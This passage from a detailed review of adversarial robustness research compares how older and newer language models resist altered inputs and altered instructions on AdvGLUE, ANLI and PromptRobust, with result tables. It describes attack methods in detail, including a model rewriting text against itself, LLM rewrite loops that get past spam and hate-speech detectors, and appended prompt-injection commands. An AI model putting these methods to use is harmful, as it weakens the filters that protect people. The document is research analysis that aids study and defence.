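| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 55.64 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 31.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 | 58.99 |
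| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 63.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | unaltered | 84.2 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 85.9 | 79.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE | 62.6 | 82.0 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 81.9 | 67.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 64.9 | 24.6 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 49.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 72.9 | 70.6 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 71.1 | 45.3 | 50.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 70.6 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 56.3 | 59.73 |

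Taken at face value, these scores show that the newer attacks undid the gain. GPT-4 lost 32 points on the Alpaca set, more than the 27 the fine-tuned classifier lost on AdvGLUE. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also shrank, from 11 points on AdvGLUE to 6 on the Alpaca set and 4 on the StableVicuna set. Almost all of GPT-4's errors were wrong labels rather than invalid answers, which it gave less than 1 per cent of the time.

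The drop varies widely by task, however. Between AdvGLUE and the Alpaca set, QQP accounts for half of GPT-4's loss and RTE for another 30 per cent. Without QQP, the two averages would be 75.4 and 62.1, a gap of 13 points instead of 23. On film reviews, GPT-4 did better on all three new sets than on AdvGLUE, probably because AdvGLUE++ has no truisms, stray links or human-written templates, which had been among the more successful attacks on GPT-4.

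The attacks transferred better from the new surrogates. The next table gives each attack program's success rate against GPT-4, averaged over tasks and counting every wrong answer as a success.

| Attack | AdvGLUE | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 9.4 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| TextFooler | 24.9 | 40.9 | 57.2 | 28.9 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 23.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
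| SememePSO | 20.9 | 42.6 | 56.7 | 31.2 |
| SemAttack | 20.2 | 50.9 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

Every attack program scored higher than its AdvGLUE figure with every surrogate model. The highest result against GPT-4 was 89.2 per cent, for SemAttack on QQP with Alpaca as the surrogate. Against GPT-3.5, BERT-ATTACK reached 100 per cent on the mismatched-genre section of MNLI with Vicuna as the surrogate. That 100 per cent may rest on very few texts, because TextFooler's neighbouring results of 76.47 and 88.24 per cent match 13 and 15 errors out of 17, and other results in the Vicuna set fit similarly small totals.

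### Did the altered texts keep their labels?

AdvGLUE had good reason to have crowd workers check its examples. Depending on the task, they rejected between half and about seven tenths of the word-level examples that had already passed the two automatic filters. Transfer between models does not show that an example's label is still correct. If an alteration changes a text's meaning so that the original label no longer fits, every competent model will be marked wrong for answering correctly, and the example will transfer very well.

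Wang, Chen and colleagues do not report a comparable round of human checking for AdvGLUE++. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) state in *An LLM can Fool Itself* that it was not filtered at all, and print examples whose meaning had changed substantially. When they applied AdvGLUE's own 15 per cent limit on changed words, the success rate of AdvGLUE++ against the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 fell from 39.2 to 6.6 per cent, counting only samples that the model had first answered correctly. Five sixths of the successes therefore came from texts with more than 15 per cent of their words changed.

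The true figure probably lies in between. The limit is too strict for short texts, because two altered words in a ten-word question exceed it, and many such texts will have kept their meaning. It also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, since a single word can change an answer. One published AdvGLUE item replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about strangers who shaped the asker's life, and is still labeled "equivalent".

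QQP is especially exposed to this problem, because swapping a word in one of two matching questions can easily stop them from matching. The scores are consistent with wrong reference answers, which would shrink or reverse a more accurate model's lead. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by 6 points on unaltered question pairs, yet scores slightly lower on the QQP part of all three AdvGLUE++ sets. On RTE, its 9-point lead shrinks to 2 on one set, vanishes on another and reverses on the third. An accuracy of 23 per cent is also far below chance on a two-way task. This is not proof, because vocabulary that fools both models equally would produce part of the same pattern, but QQP's 69-point fall is the least trustworthy number in the comparison.

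AdvGLUE++ is still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of language models compressed by low-rank methods, measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++ on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. Under this measure, any QQP pair whose meaning the attack changed will count as lost robustness.

### Letting the model attack itself

A direct attack needs no surrogate, but running the older programs this way on a large model takes a lot of computation. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK directly on the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 and report a success rate of zero. They also report zero for RoBERTa, which is hard to reconcile with the AdvGLUE work, where TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95 per cent of the film reviews they had classified correctly. The Flan-T5 result is therefore weak evidence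 of robustness, especially since the BERT model in the 2025 study was right only 48 per cent of the time before any attack.

Xu and colleagues found a cheaper method, PromptAttack, in which the model writes adversarial examples against itself. The request has three parts:

1. It gives the original sample with its correct label.
2. It asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label.
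3. It specifies one of nine edits. Three change characters (misspell up to two words, alter up to two letters, add stray characters at the end), three change words (use synonyms, delete unimportant words, add neutral ones) and three work on the sentence (append a random user handle, paraphrase, change the syntax).

Character and word edits had to stay within the 15 per cent limit. Sentence edits had to score at least as high as the average AdvGLUE example on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original. The main version of the attack tries all nine edits and counts as a success if any of them makes the model answer wrongly. Another version adds five worked examples of the edit to the request. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on samples that the model answered correctly before the attack.

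| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++, filtered | AdvGLUE++, unfiltered | PromptAttack | PromptAttack with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 9.8 | 40.4 | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 40.8 | 10.4 | 46.6 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 48.3 |

On film reviews, PromptAttack with examples fooled GPT-3.5 on 75 per cent of the samples, against 33 per cent for AdvGLUE. Tiny edits could be enough, such as adding a smiley typed as a colon and a bracket. In another case, adding "simply" before "felt" in a complaint that a film seemed to last for days switched GPT-3.5's answer from negative to positive.

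Much of the difference arises because PromptAttack gives the attacker nine attempts per text and AdvGLUE gives only one. No single edit fooled GPT-3.5 more than 17 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3.5 also ran at its default settings, which can give different answers to the same request, so repeated attempts would produce some errors without any attack. Even so, a user can easily make nine attempts, and the result shows how much AdvGLUE's 25.5 per cent understated what a simple direct attack could do.

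### Rewriting with feedback

Two years later, PromptAttack had nearly stopped working, at least on other tasks. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, using tasks that involved detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Even with its filters on meaning switched off, its success rate never exceeded 1.15 per cent. Newer models probably cope better with random edits. The tasks also differ, since a spam message usually contains several signs that it is spam, while the sentiment of a one-line film review can depend on one word.

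Sultana and colleagues then replaced the fixed list of edits with a loop of language models, called Dynamic Deceptor. One model generates an explanation of why the target answered correctly, a second turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, and a third writes the new text. A fourth scores the new text's similarity to the original. If the target still answers correctly, or the similarity is too low, the loop repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. An attack on GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text.

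| Success rate against GPT-4o, % | PromptAttack | Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0 | 51.5 |
| Second spam dataset | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Fake news (LIAR dataset) | 1.2 | 65.5 |

The labels are at least as doubtful here as in AdvGLUE++. Sultana and colleagues read through the rewrites and found that hate speech and toxic comments had often become less aggressive, placeholders had replaced links and phone numbers in spam, and some false news statements had been given a fictional setting. All of these rewrites had passed the similarity check. If a rewrite removes the abuse from a message, GPT-4o may be right to stop labelling it hateful. The 97 per cent figure for hate speech therefore mixes evasion with real changes of content, and there are no human labels to separate the two.

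### The 2026 tests of decision models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in *JevAdvBench*. Their main target was Jev, a model from TypeSafe that takes an instruction and a text but returns a choice, a probability or a score instead of writing an answer. They attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly. They also repeated the unaltered requests to measure how often the answer changed without an attack, which happened in 0.17 per cent of calls. Language models reviewed every altered text and removed the 28 per cent whose correct answer might have changed.

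With those controls, the classic edits had little effect. Synonyms changed 9.1 per cent of Jev's correct decisions and paraphrases changed 8.0 per cent. Character edits changed 24.1 per cent, but the successful ones needed a median of 578 queries. TextFooler had overturned most of BERT's correct decisions on film reviews with far fewer queries.

Adding a flawed argument worked far better than spelling, synonym and paraphrase edits. In one question about how many disposable cards a customer can create per day, Jev correctly chose the category "limit" after every such edit. When the attacker appended a bad argument for "balance", Jev chose that instead, with a confidence of about 0.96. Flawed arguments changed 77.2 per cent of correct decisions and a stated opinion from a third party changed 57.5 per cent, though neither contains a command. Commands to ignore the task, a form of prompt injection,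 changed 92.0 per cent. The flawed arguments resemble AdvGLUE's distracting additions more than its synonyms, but unlike those additions, they bear on the question.

One limitation is that most of the reference answers were Jev's stable answers over ten runs. Three language-model reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of them, so this probably has little effect on the success rates. Jev is also not a chat model, so its resistance to synonyms may not carry over to chat models.

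In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same version of Jev and found classic edits much more damaging on some tasks. They combined character, word and sentence attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler, SememePSO and two PromptAttack edits, and counted a sample as lost if any of them worked. On 50 film reviews from SST-2, the attacks changed 93.9 per cent of Jev's correct choices. The figure fell to 73.5 per cent when they counted only altered texts from which both GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could recover the original label. On 60 requests to select the right software function, it was only 3.3 per cent with or without this check.

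The figures of 73.5 per cent here and 9.1 per cent for synonyms in the other study conflict less than they seem to, because Lan and colleagues pool many attacks and short film reviews are unusually fragile. Benchmarks built on SST-2 will exaggerate how easily such edits disturb a model whose task has a clear-cut answer.

The label check cut the success rate on Jev from 69.7 to 36.6 per cent over all tasks, and from 98.0 to 20.4 per cent on a retrieval task, where the model picks the relevant passage. The unchecked rates therefore overstate the damage, but the checked rates may understate it, because the check itself uses language models and wrongly rejects valid alterations that also fool GPT-5 mini.

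Both studies then tested their attack texts on other decision models without any further search. Lan and colleagues measured success rates of 12.5 to 22.5 per cent on five models after the label check, roughly a third to three fifths of the rate on Jev. Hu and colleagues measured 34.0 to 51.7 per cent on eight open models, which they call lower bounds because they had not run a search against those models. On 465 pairings of a question with an attack method, Hu and colleagues also found that the first proposal succeeded 13.1 per cent of the time and the full search 43.2 per cent.

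Lan and colleagues repeated AdvGLUE's selection step, favouring texts that fooled more of six models, but also tested 24 models not used in the selection. All 24 made errors on the 141 selected texts, and the most resistant failed on 11.4 per cent of those whose originals it had classified correctly.

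## How far did instruction-tuned models get on ANLI?

ANLI's texts read normally, unlike AdvGLUE's altered ones, and the difficulty is in working out whether the hypothesis follows from the passage. GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020, and ChatGPT scored 45 per cent on the third round in 2023. The two best models in a November 2026 comparison averaged 75 and 78 per cent over the three rounds. A human checker agrees with the hypothesis writer's label about 85 per cent of the time.

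### One item and what makes it hard

A first-round passage describes Eduard Schulte, a German industrialist who was "one of the first to warn the Allies" about the Holocaust. The hypothesis is that Schulte was the only person to warn them. The correct label is contradiction, because "one of the first" implies that there were others, but BERT predicted "neutral". The passage and hypothesis contain no misspellings or strange synonyms, and they share most of their important words.

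Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference needed to label them correctly, which took an expert linguist several hundred hours. Many items need more than one kind. In each round, about six in ten depend on common knowledge or a sense of what is plausible. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, matter in 41 per cent of first-round items. Between 25 and 29 per cent require working out who or what a name or phrase refers to. Only 5 or 6 per cent contain spelling errors.

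Small details matter more in ANLI than in simpler inference data. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) measures how much performance drops when a graph of simple statements replaces each text. The drop was 1.9 points on image captions and 14 on ANLI, where the answer often depends on a date, a comparison or an embedded clause that such a graph can lose.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the texts and measured how much of each system's lead over guessing remained. For example, a model that falls from 73 to 43 per cent accuracy, with chance at 33, would keep 10 of its 40 points, or a quarter. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72 per cent of their lead on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. MNLI contains accidental clues, such as negation in contradictions, that remain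 when the nouns are deleted. ANLI is much harder to score well on without reading the passage.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The table below gives accuracy by round, in per cent. The GPT-3, LaMDA-PT and FLAN figures come from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT. FLAN's instruction tuning left out inference tasks. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the best score on each round, all from models trained on MNLI, SNLI or QNLI rather than ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the base version of OLMo 3, an open model, without instruction tuning. They adjusted its scores in this table to remove any constant preference for one answer.

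| Model | Examples shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | 0 | – | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | 50 | – | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| LaMDA-PT (2021) | 0 | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAN (2021) | 0 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| FLAN (2021) | 6 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 0 | – | – | 44.7 |
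| Best of 19 fine-tuned models (2023) | fine-tuned | 66.0 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters (2026) | 0 | 63.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters (2026) | 0 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters (2026) | 5 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that every version except the largest scored almost exactly at chance. The largest showed "signs of life" only on the third round, with examples in its input. An even bigger model did not do much better. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, scored 36.6 per cent on round two with no examples and 39.7 per cent with one. GPT-3 scored 35.4 and 33.9 per cent respectively.

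Instruction tuning helped more than size did. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT, the same model before instruction tuning, by 8 points on the first and third rounds and by 4 on the second. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar comparison for T0, another instruction-tuned model that had no training on inference. T0 beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset tested, while the same model without instruction tuning did not. However, accuracy was still low, and showing FLAN six solved examples made it worse on all three rounds. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), a smaller T0 with 3 billion parameters also learned slowly from ANLI itself, averaging 36.6 per cent on round one after training on 32 examples and 51.2 per cent after 512.

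ChatGPT did not improve on FLAN. In February 2023, Wang and colleagues ran it without examples on all 1,200 test items of the third round, and it got 44.7 per cent right. That was the highest accuracy of the ten models in their study, but only 2.4 points, or about 29 items, above the much smaller BART-L. text-davinci-003 got 37.1 per cent right, and the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 got 31.4 per cent, which is below chance.

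GPT-J and BLOOM both scored 33.5 per cent, or 402 of 1,200 items. The test set has exactly 402 items labelled "entailment" and 402 labelled "neutral". This strongly suggests that each model gave the same label to every item, as both seem to have done on AdvGLUE.

A score in the mid-40s is also less impressive than its margin over chance (33 per cent) suggests. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses from ANLI and other inference data, and it scored 42.8 per cent on the third round, compared with 44.4 for the version that also read the passages. ChatGPT had no such training on the task, so it probably reached its 44.7 in a different way, but neither its score nor RoBERTa's is evidence of much successful inference.

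The original GPT-4 appears to have no score on the full ANLI test sets. The closest substitute is its result on the ANLI items that Wang and colleagues adopted into AdvGLUE's MNLI task. Attack success rates of 61.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 36.8 per cent for GPT-4 correspond to accuracies of 38.9 and 63.2 per cent. The published figures are not broken down by round, so GPT-4's accuracy cannot be compared with ChatGPT's 44.7 per cent on round three. The 24-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a valid comparison because both models answered the same items, and it is far larger than any gain in the previous two years.

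### Models of 2025 and 2026

Small models have since caught up with ChatGPT. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open instruction-tuned models on round three and reported macro-F1, an average over the three labels that is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced. With no examples, the small versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, with about 4 billion parameters, scored between 45.5 and 47.0. The larger versions, with up to 30 billion, scored between 60.0 and 61.5. Solved examples raised every model's score by 2.4 to 6.8 points, and Gemma 3 27B scored highest, with 66.8 using 24 examples. The scores with examples are the best of many configurations, so they slightly overstate performance.

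Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the widest recent comparison in November 2026. All their models were given no examples and answered in one word, and only Grok 4.7 reasoned first, because its reasoning can't be switched off. The next table shows each model's average accuracy over the three ANLI rounds and its accuracy on MNLI, the closest thing to a clean version of the task. These accuracies don't include the adjustment, so OLMo's averages are about 2 points lower than the round-by-round figures imply. The first row is the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI and three other inference datasets, with the MNLI score they reported.

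| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned (2019) | 91.0 | 56.1 | 34.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 88.8 | 51.4 | 37.4 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | 67.2 | 55.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 89.3 | 61.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 10.1 |
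| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 88.9 | 75.2 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 | −6.1 |

Qwen3.8 and the larger OLMo 3 are similar in size and almost equal on MNLI, but Qwen3.8 is 14 points ahead on ANLI. OLMo 3 is a base model, so instruction tuning may explain part of that lead. Instruction tuning can't explain all the progress since 2020, because the larger OLMo 3 scores 22 to 26 points higher than GPT-3 did on rounds two and three without examples. Neither model was instruction-tuned, and OLMo 3 has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters. The larger OLMo 3 also beats the best of Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned models by 7 or 8 points on every round. Newer training data may be better suited to the task, and may also contain ANLI itself.

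DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score is probably due to the test format. Without reasoning, the model heavily favoured one answer, giving it to 59 per cent of unaltered items in RTE, a two-way task. Its score on this test is therefore not the best it could do.

Grok 4.7 is the only model that did better on ANLI than on MNLI. It is also the only one that kept about as much of its lead on ANLI (38 per cent) as on MNLI (43 per cent) when the nouns were missing. Its results cover only the first 400 items of each task. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps with this kind of inference, but this is only one model, and there is no non-reasoning version to compare it with. Its weak MNLI score may be due to unreliable labels. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new items in MNLI's style and kept only those whose labels volunteers had confirmed, Grok 4.7 got 98.2 per cent right, but the new items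 were easy for every model.

No comparable ANLI scores appear to exist for the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### How high could a score go?

People also disagree about ANLI. In the figures that Nie and colleagues give, a checker chose the label that the writer had intended 86.1, 84.6 and 83.9 per cent of the time in the three rounds. The rates for SNLI and MNLI are similar, at 85.8 and 85.2 per cent. They also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

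κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, about a third when three labels are equally common. Kappa is 0.68 on the third-round test set, so two annotators chose the same label about 79 per cent of the time.

One first-round passage describes a politician named Karanth as the elder brother of a noted novelist. The hypothesis is that Karanth had a brother who was both a novelist and a politician. The writer and two checkers chose "neutral" because the passage does not mention the brother being a politician, while the other checker thought the hypothesis followed.

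A model can exceed these rates, because the official label is a majority verdict, which a model can match more often than one person does. RoBERTa's 91.0 on MNLI, for example, is well above the human checkers' 85.2. The expert linguist's reading gives a higher estimate of the ceiling. The linguist disagreed with the official label on 3.3, 2.5 and 2.2 per cent of items in the three rounds, and found about 3 per cent ambiguous, so by that count a perfect reader would score about 95 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because the linguist saw the official labels while explaining them, which makes a doubtful label easier to accept.

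Some labels are also out of date. One passage describes a 2004 horror film as a remake of a 1978 film with the same title, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The official answer is entailment, which was correct in 2019. A model that assumes the year is 2026, when the films are 48 and 22 years old, would correctly answer "contradiction" but be marked wrong.

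### Does ANLI measure RoBERTa's blind spots?

ANLI's writers kept trying until a particular model failed, so the data may reflect that model's weaknesses rather than general difficulty. *CLUES* (2021), a few-shot learning benchmark, excludes ANLI partly for this reason, describing its construction as biased against RoBERTa.

The scores partly support this. After training on the same data, including ANLI, RoBERTa beat XLNet on MNLI (91.0 to 89.6) and on ANLI's first round (73.8 to 67.6), where the writers were trying to fool BERT. XLNet led on the second and third rounds (50.7 to 48.9 and 48.3 to 44.4), where they were trying to fool RoBERTa. BERT was 5 points behind RoBERTa on MNLI but within a point of it on those two rounds.

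Nie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In the later rounds, they picked a RoBERTa model at random from a group for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The models still scored only 19.3 and 20.4 per cent on their own rounds, well below chance, which Nie and colleagues take to mean that the writers had found weaknesses common to the whole model class. They thus answer the concern about a single copy but concede the one about RoBERTa as a family. They add that the method works with any model, so researchers can use a more varied group or collect a new round when the old ones become too easy. Williams and colleagues also recommend more diverse target models.

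The kinds of inference changed between rounds. The share of items that depend on numbers fell from 41 per cent in the first round to 39 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Most of that fall probably came from the third round's wider range of passages, since numbers matter in 40 per cent of Wikipedia items but only 17 per cent of news items and 4 per cent of fiction items. Some of the change may also reflect writers adapting to the target model.

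As with AdvGLUE, the bias favours chat models, which lead RoBERTa on the later rounds partly because the items weren't written to fool them. But the items are hard for other models too. The larger version of OLMo 3, which shares neither RoBERTa's architecture nor its training data, drops from 74.0 per cent accuracy on round one to 61.1 on round two, although both rounds use passages from Wikipedia. If the second-round writers had exploited only weaknesses peculiar to RoBERTa, OLMo 3 should have lost little or no accuracy.

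## What happens when the instruction is perturbed instead of the input?

AdvGLUE and ANLI make the input text difficult, whereas the attacks that Zhu and colleagues published in June 2023 alter the instruction. They later renamed their study from PromptBench to PromptRobust and kept the old name for a software library (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covers 22 datasets and includes the study's attacks.

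Replacing words in an instruction with near-synonyms lowered the scores of six instruction-tuned models by about a third on average. Over all seven attacks, the loss ranged from 8 per cent for GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 to 69 per cent for Vicuna. Two years later, format changes shifted GPT-4.1's accuracy by only about 3 points. But nobody had searched for the formats that would lower its accuracy most, so this result does not show how accurate it would be under attack.

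### One instruction, seven attacks

Zhu and colleagues search for a single change to the instruction that lowers a model's performance across a whole dataset. They compare this to universal perturbations in image recognition, where one fixed pattern makes a model misclassify almost any image. The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate wording is tested on many samples, and finding one altered instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. The team therefore used at most 1,000 samples per dataset, and only 200 from each GLUE task for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

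The paper illustrates each of its seven attacks with the same instruction: "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to {}". A program fills in the braces.

| Attack | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | characters | "instructor" becomes "instructorr", "answer" becomes "answers" |
| DeepWordBug | characters | "instructor" becomes "iestructor", "answer" becomes "answex" |
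| TextFooler | words | "instructor" becomes "prof", "answer" becomes "address" |
| BERT-ATTACK | words | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| CheckList | sentence | the random string KjPJJ2a7RB appears before the braces |
| StressTest | sentence | "and false is not true" appears before the braces |
| Semantic | whole instruction | the text becomes "Compute the result of {}" |

The semantic attack is the only new one. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages, including Arabic, Japanese and French, and Google's translation service turned them back into English. The translated instructions imitate the phrasing of people who think in another language.

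The character changes look like ordinary typing errors, but some word changes alter the request. Replacing "answer" with "address" in an instruction to calculate the answer to a problem makes the instruction meaningless. The word probably passed as a synonym because both words can mean "respond to". Zhu and colleagues let TextFooler use substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.6, while Jin and colleagues required 0.7, but Zhu and colleagues also required the whole instruction to stay close to the original on a separate similarity score.

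To check how often altered instructions kept their meaning, Zhu and colleagues showed five volunteers 100 of them next to the originals. The volunteers accepted at least 85 per cent. One that they rejected told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing. Leaving out the kind they rejected reduced the average performance loss from each of the two word-level attacks by only 2 points, to 29 and 31 per cent.

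### What the attacks cost each model

The study began with nine models and dropped Dolly, Cerebras-GPT and GPT-NeoX, which could not do many of the tasks even with clean instructions. The 13 datasets cover the five GLUE tasks of AdvGLUE, three other GLUE tasks, exam questions, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics.

For each dataset, the team wrote ten instructions that state the task directly and ten that give the model a role, such as "a sentiment analysis tool". Each came with and without three solved examples, for a total of 40 instructions of four types. The attacks started from the three best instructions of each type for each model. Applying seven attacks to these 12 instructions across 13 datasets and five models would give 5,460 altered instructions. The paper reports 4,788 because it leaves out 672 for Vicuna and Llama 2 on four datasets where their output was meaningless.

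The next table gives the average performance drop rate (PDR), the share of the clean score lost. The row for GPT-4, the sixth model, uses instructions that the search found for ChatGPT.

| Model | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | CheckList | StressTest | Semantic | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
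| Flan-UL2, 20 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Flan-T5-large, 0.8 billion | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
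| Average | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | – |

Word-level attacks did the most damage on average, and BERT-ATTACK was the most effective attack on every model. The paper's introduction gives the word-level loss as 39 per cent, but its results section gives 33, which matches the table. No overall average in the published tables is 39, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

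Two attacks that introduce typing errors lowered the scores of GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 by no more than 4 per cent and ChatGPT's by at most 14 per cent, while Llama 2 and Vicuna lost between 41 and 81 per cent. Vicuna's figures call for caution because it already got most answers wrong under clean instructions.

The attacks' effects also varied widely around these averages. BERT-ATTACK's average on GPT-4 is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so some altered instructions badly damaged the results while others had little effect. The effects also varied by task. BERT-ATTACK lowered the models' scores by 52 per cent on QNLI and 10 per cent on a set of United Nations translations. StressTest's truisms lowered scores by 25 per cent on MRPC, another test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and by 2 per cent on reading comprehension.

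An altered instruction can lead to wrong labels or to invalid answers, as when one model responded to a misspelt instruction with "None of the above choices". To find out why, Zhu and colleagues measured each word's influence on the output by the size of the loss gradient at that word. In one film review, "awful" had the most influence under a clean instruction, but when the instruction was misspelt, the influence moved to "Qetermine" in the instruction. This fits the idea that odd words distract the model, but it rests on a few selected examples. In another example, adding "and true is true" increased the influence of the correct label, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

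A search for words associated with robust or fragile instructions found no general pattern. On CoLA, a test of grammatical correctness, instructions to Flan-T5-large that contained "acting" or "detection" were more robust than those with "analyze" or "assess". On MRPC, the fragile and robust instructions used largely the same words.

### Why GPT-4's loss is probably an underestimate

Zhu and colleagues judged a direct search against GPT-4 too expensive, so they tested it only with a transfer attack. Altered instructions transferred poorly between the other models. Those that BERT-ATTACK found for ChatGPT lowered its score by 34 per cent on average, but the most damaging of them lowered Flan-T5-large's score by only 5 per cent and Flan-UL2's by 8 per cent. Instructions found for Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's score by 18 per cent. Vicuna often did better with an instruction altered to attack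 another model than with its own clean one.

GPT-4's performance fell 27 per cent on BERT-ATTACK instructions generated against ChatGPT, far more than the two Flan models' did. The two OpenAI models probably share more weaknesses with each other than with Google's. Attacking GPT-4 directly would very likely have found more damaging wordings, so its average drop of 0.08 is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. Flan-UL2 has the same average drop under attacks aimed directly at it, which is stronger evidence of robustness.

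The paper's table by dataset has two exceptions to its conclusion that GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT on all tasks. GPT-4 lost 24 per cent on SST-2, compared with 17 per cent for ChatGPT, and 27 per cent on reading comprehension, compared with 22 per cent, even though the altered instructions had been designed to hurt ChatGPT.

### Solved examples protect the model

The simplest protection in the study was to add solved examples after the instruction. Without them, the average loss was 33 per cent for instructions that state the task and 34 per cent for those that assign a role. With three examples, it was 21 per cent for both. The attack did not change the examples, so the prompt still contained the allowed answers and a sample of the task when the instruction was garbled.

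The benefit of examples varied widely. On QQP, they cut the loss for task instructions from 43 to 16 per cent. On RTE, they cut it only from 33 to 31 per cent, and on WNLI, a small inference test built from ambiguous pronouns, they made no real difference.

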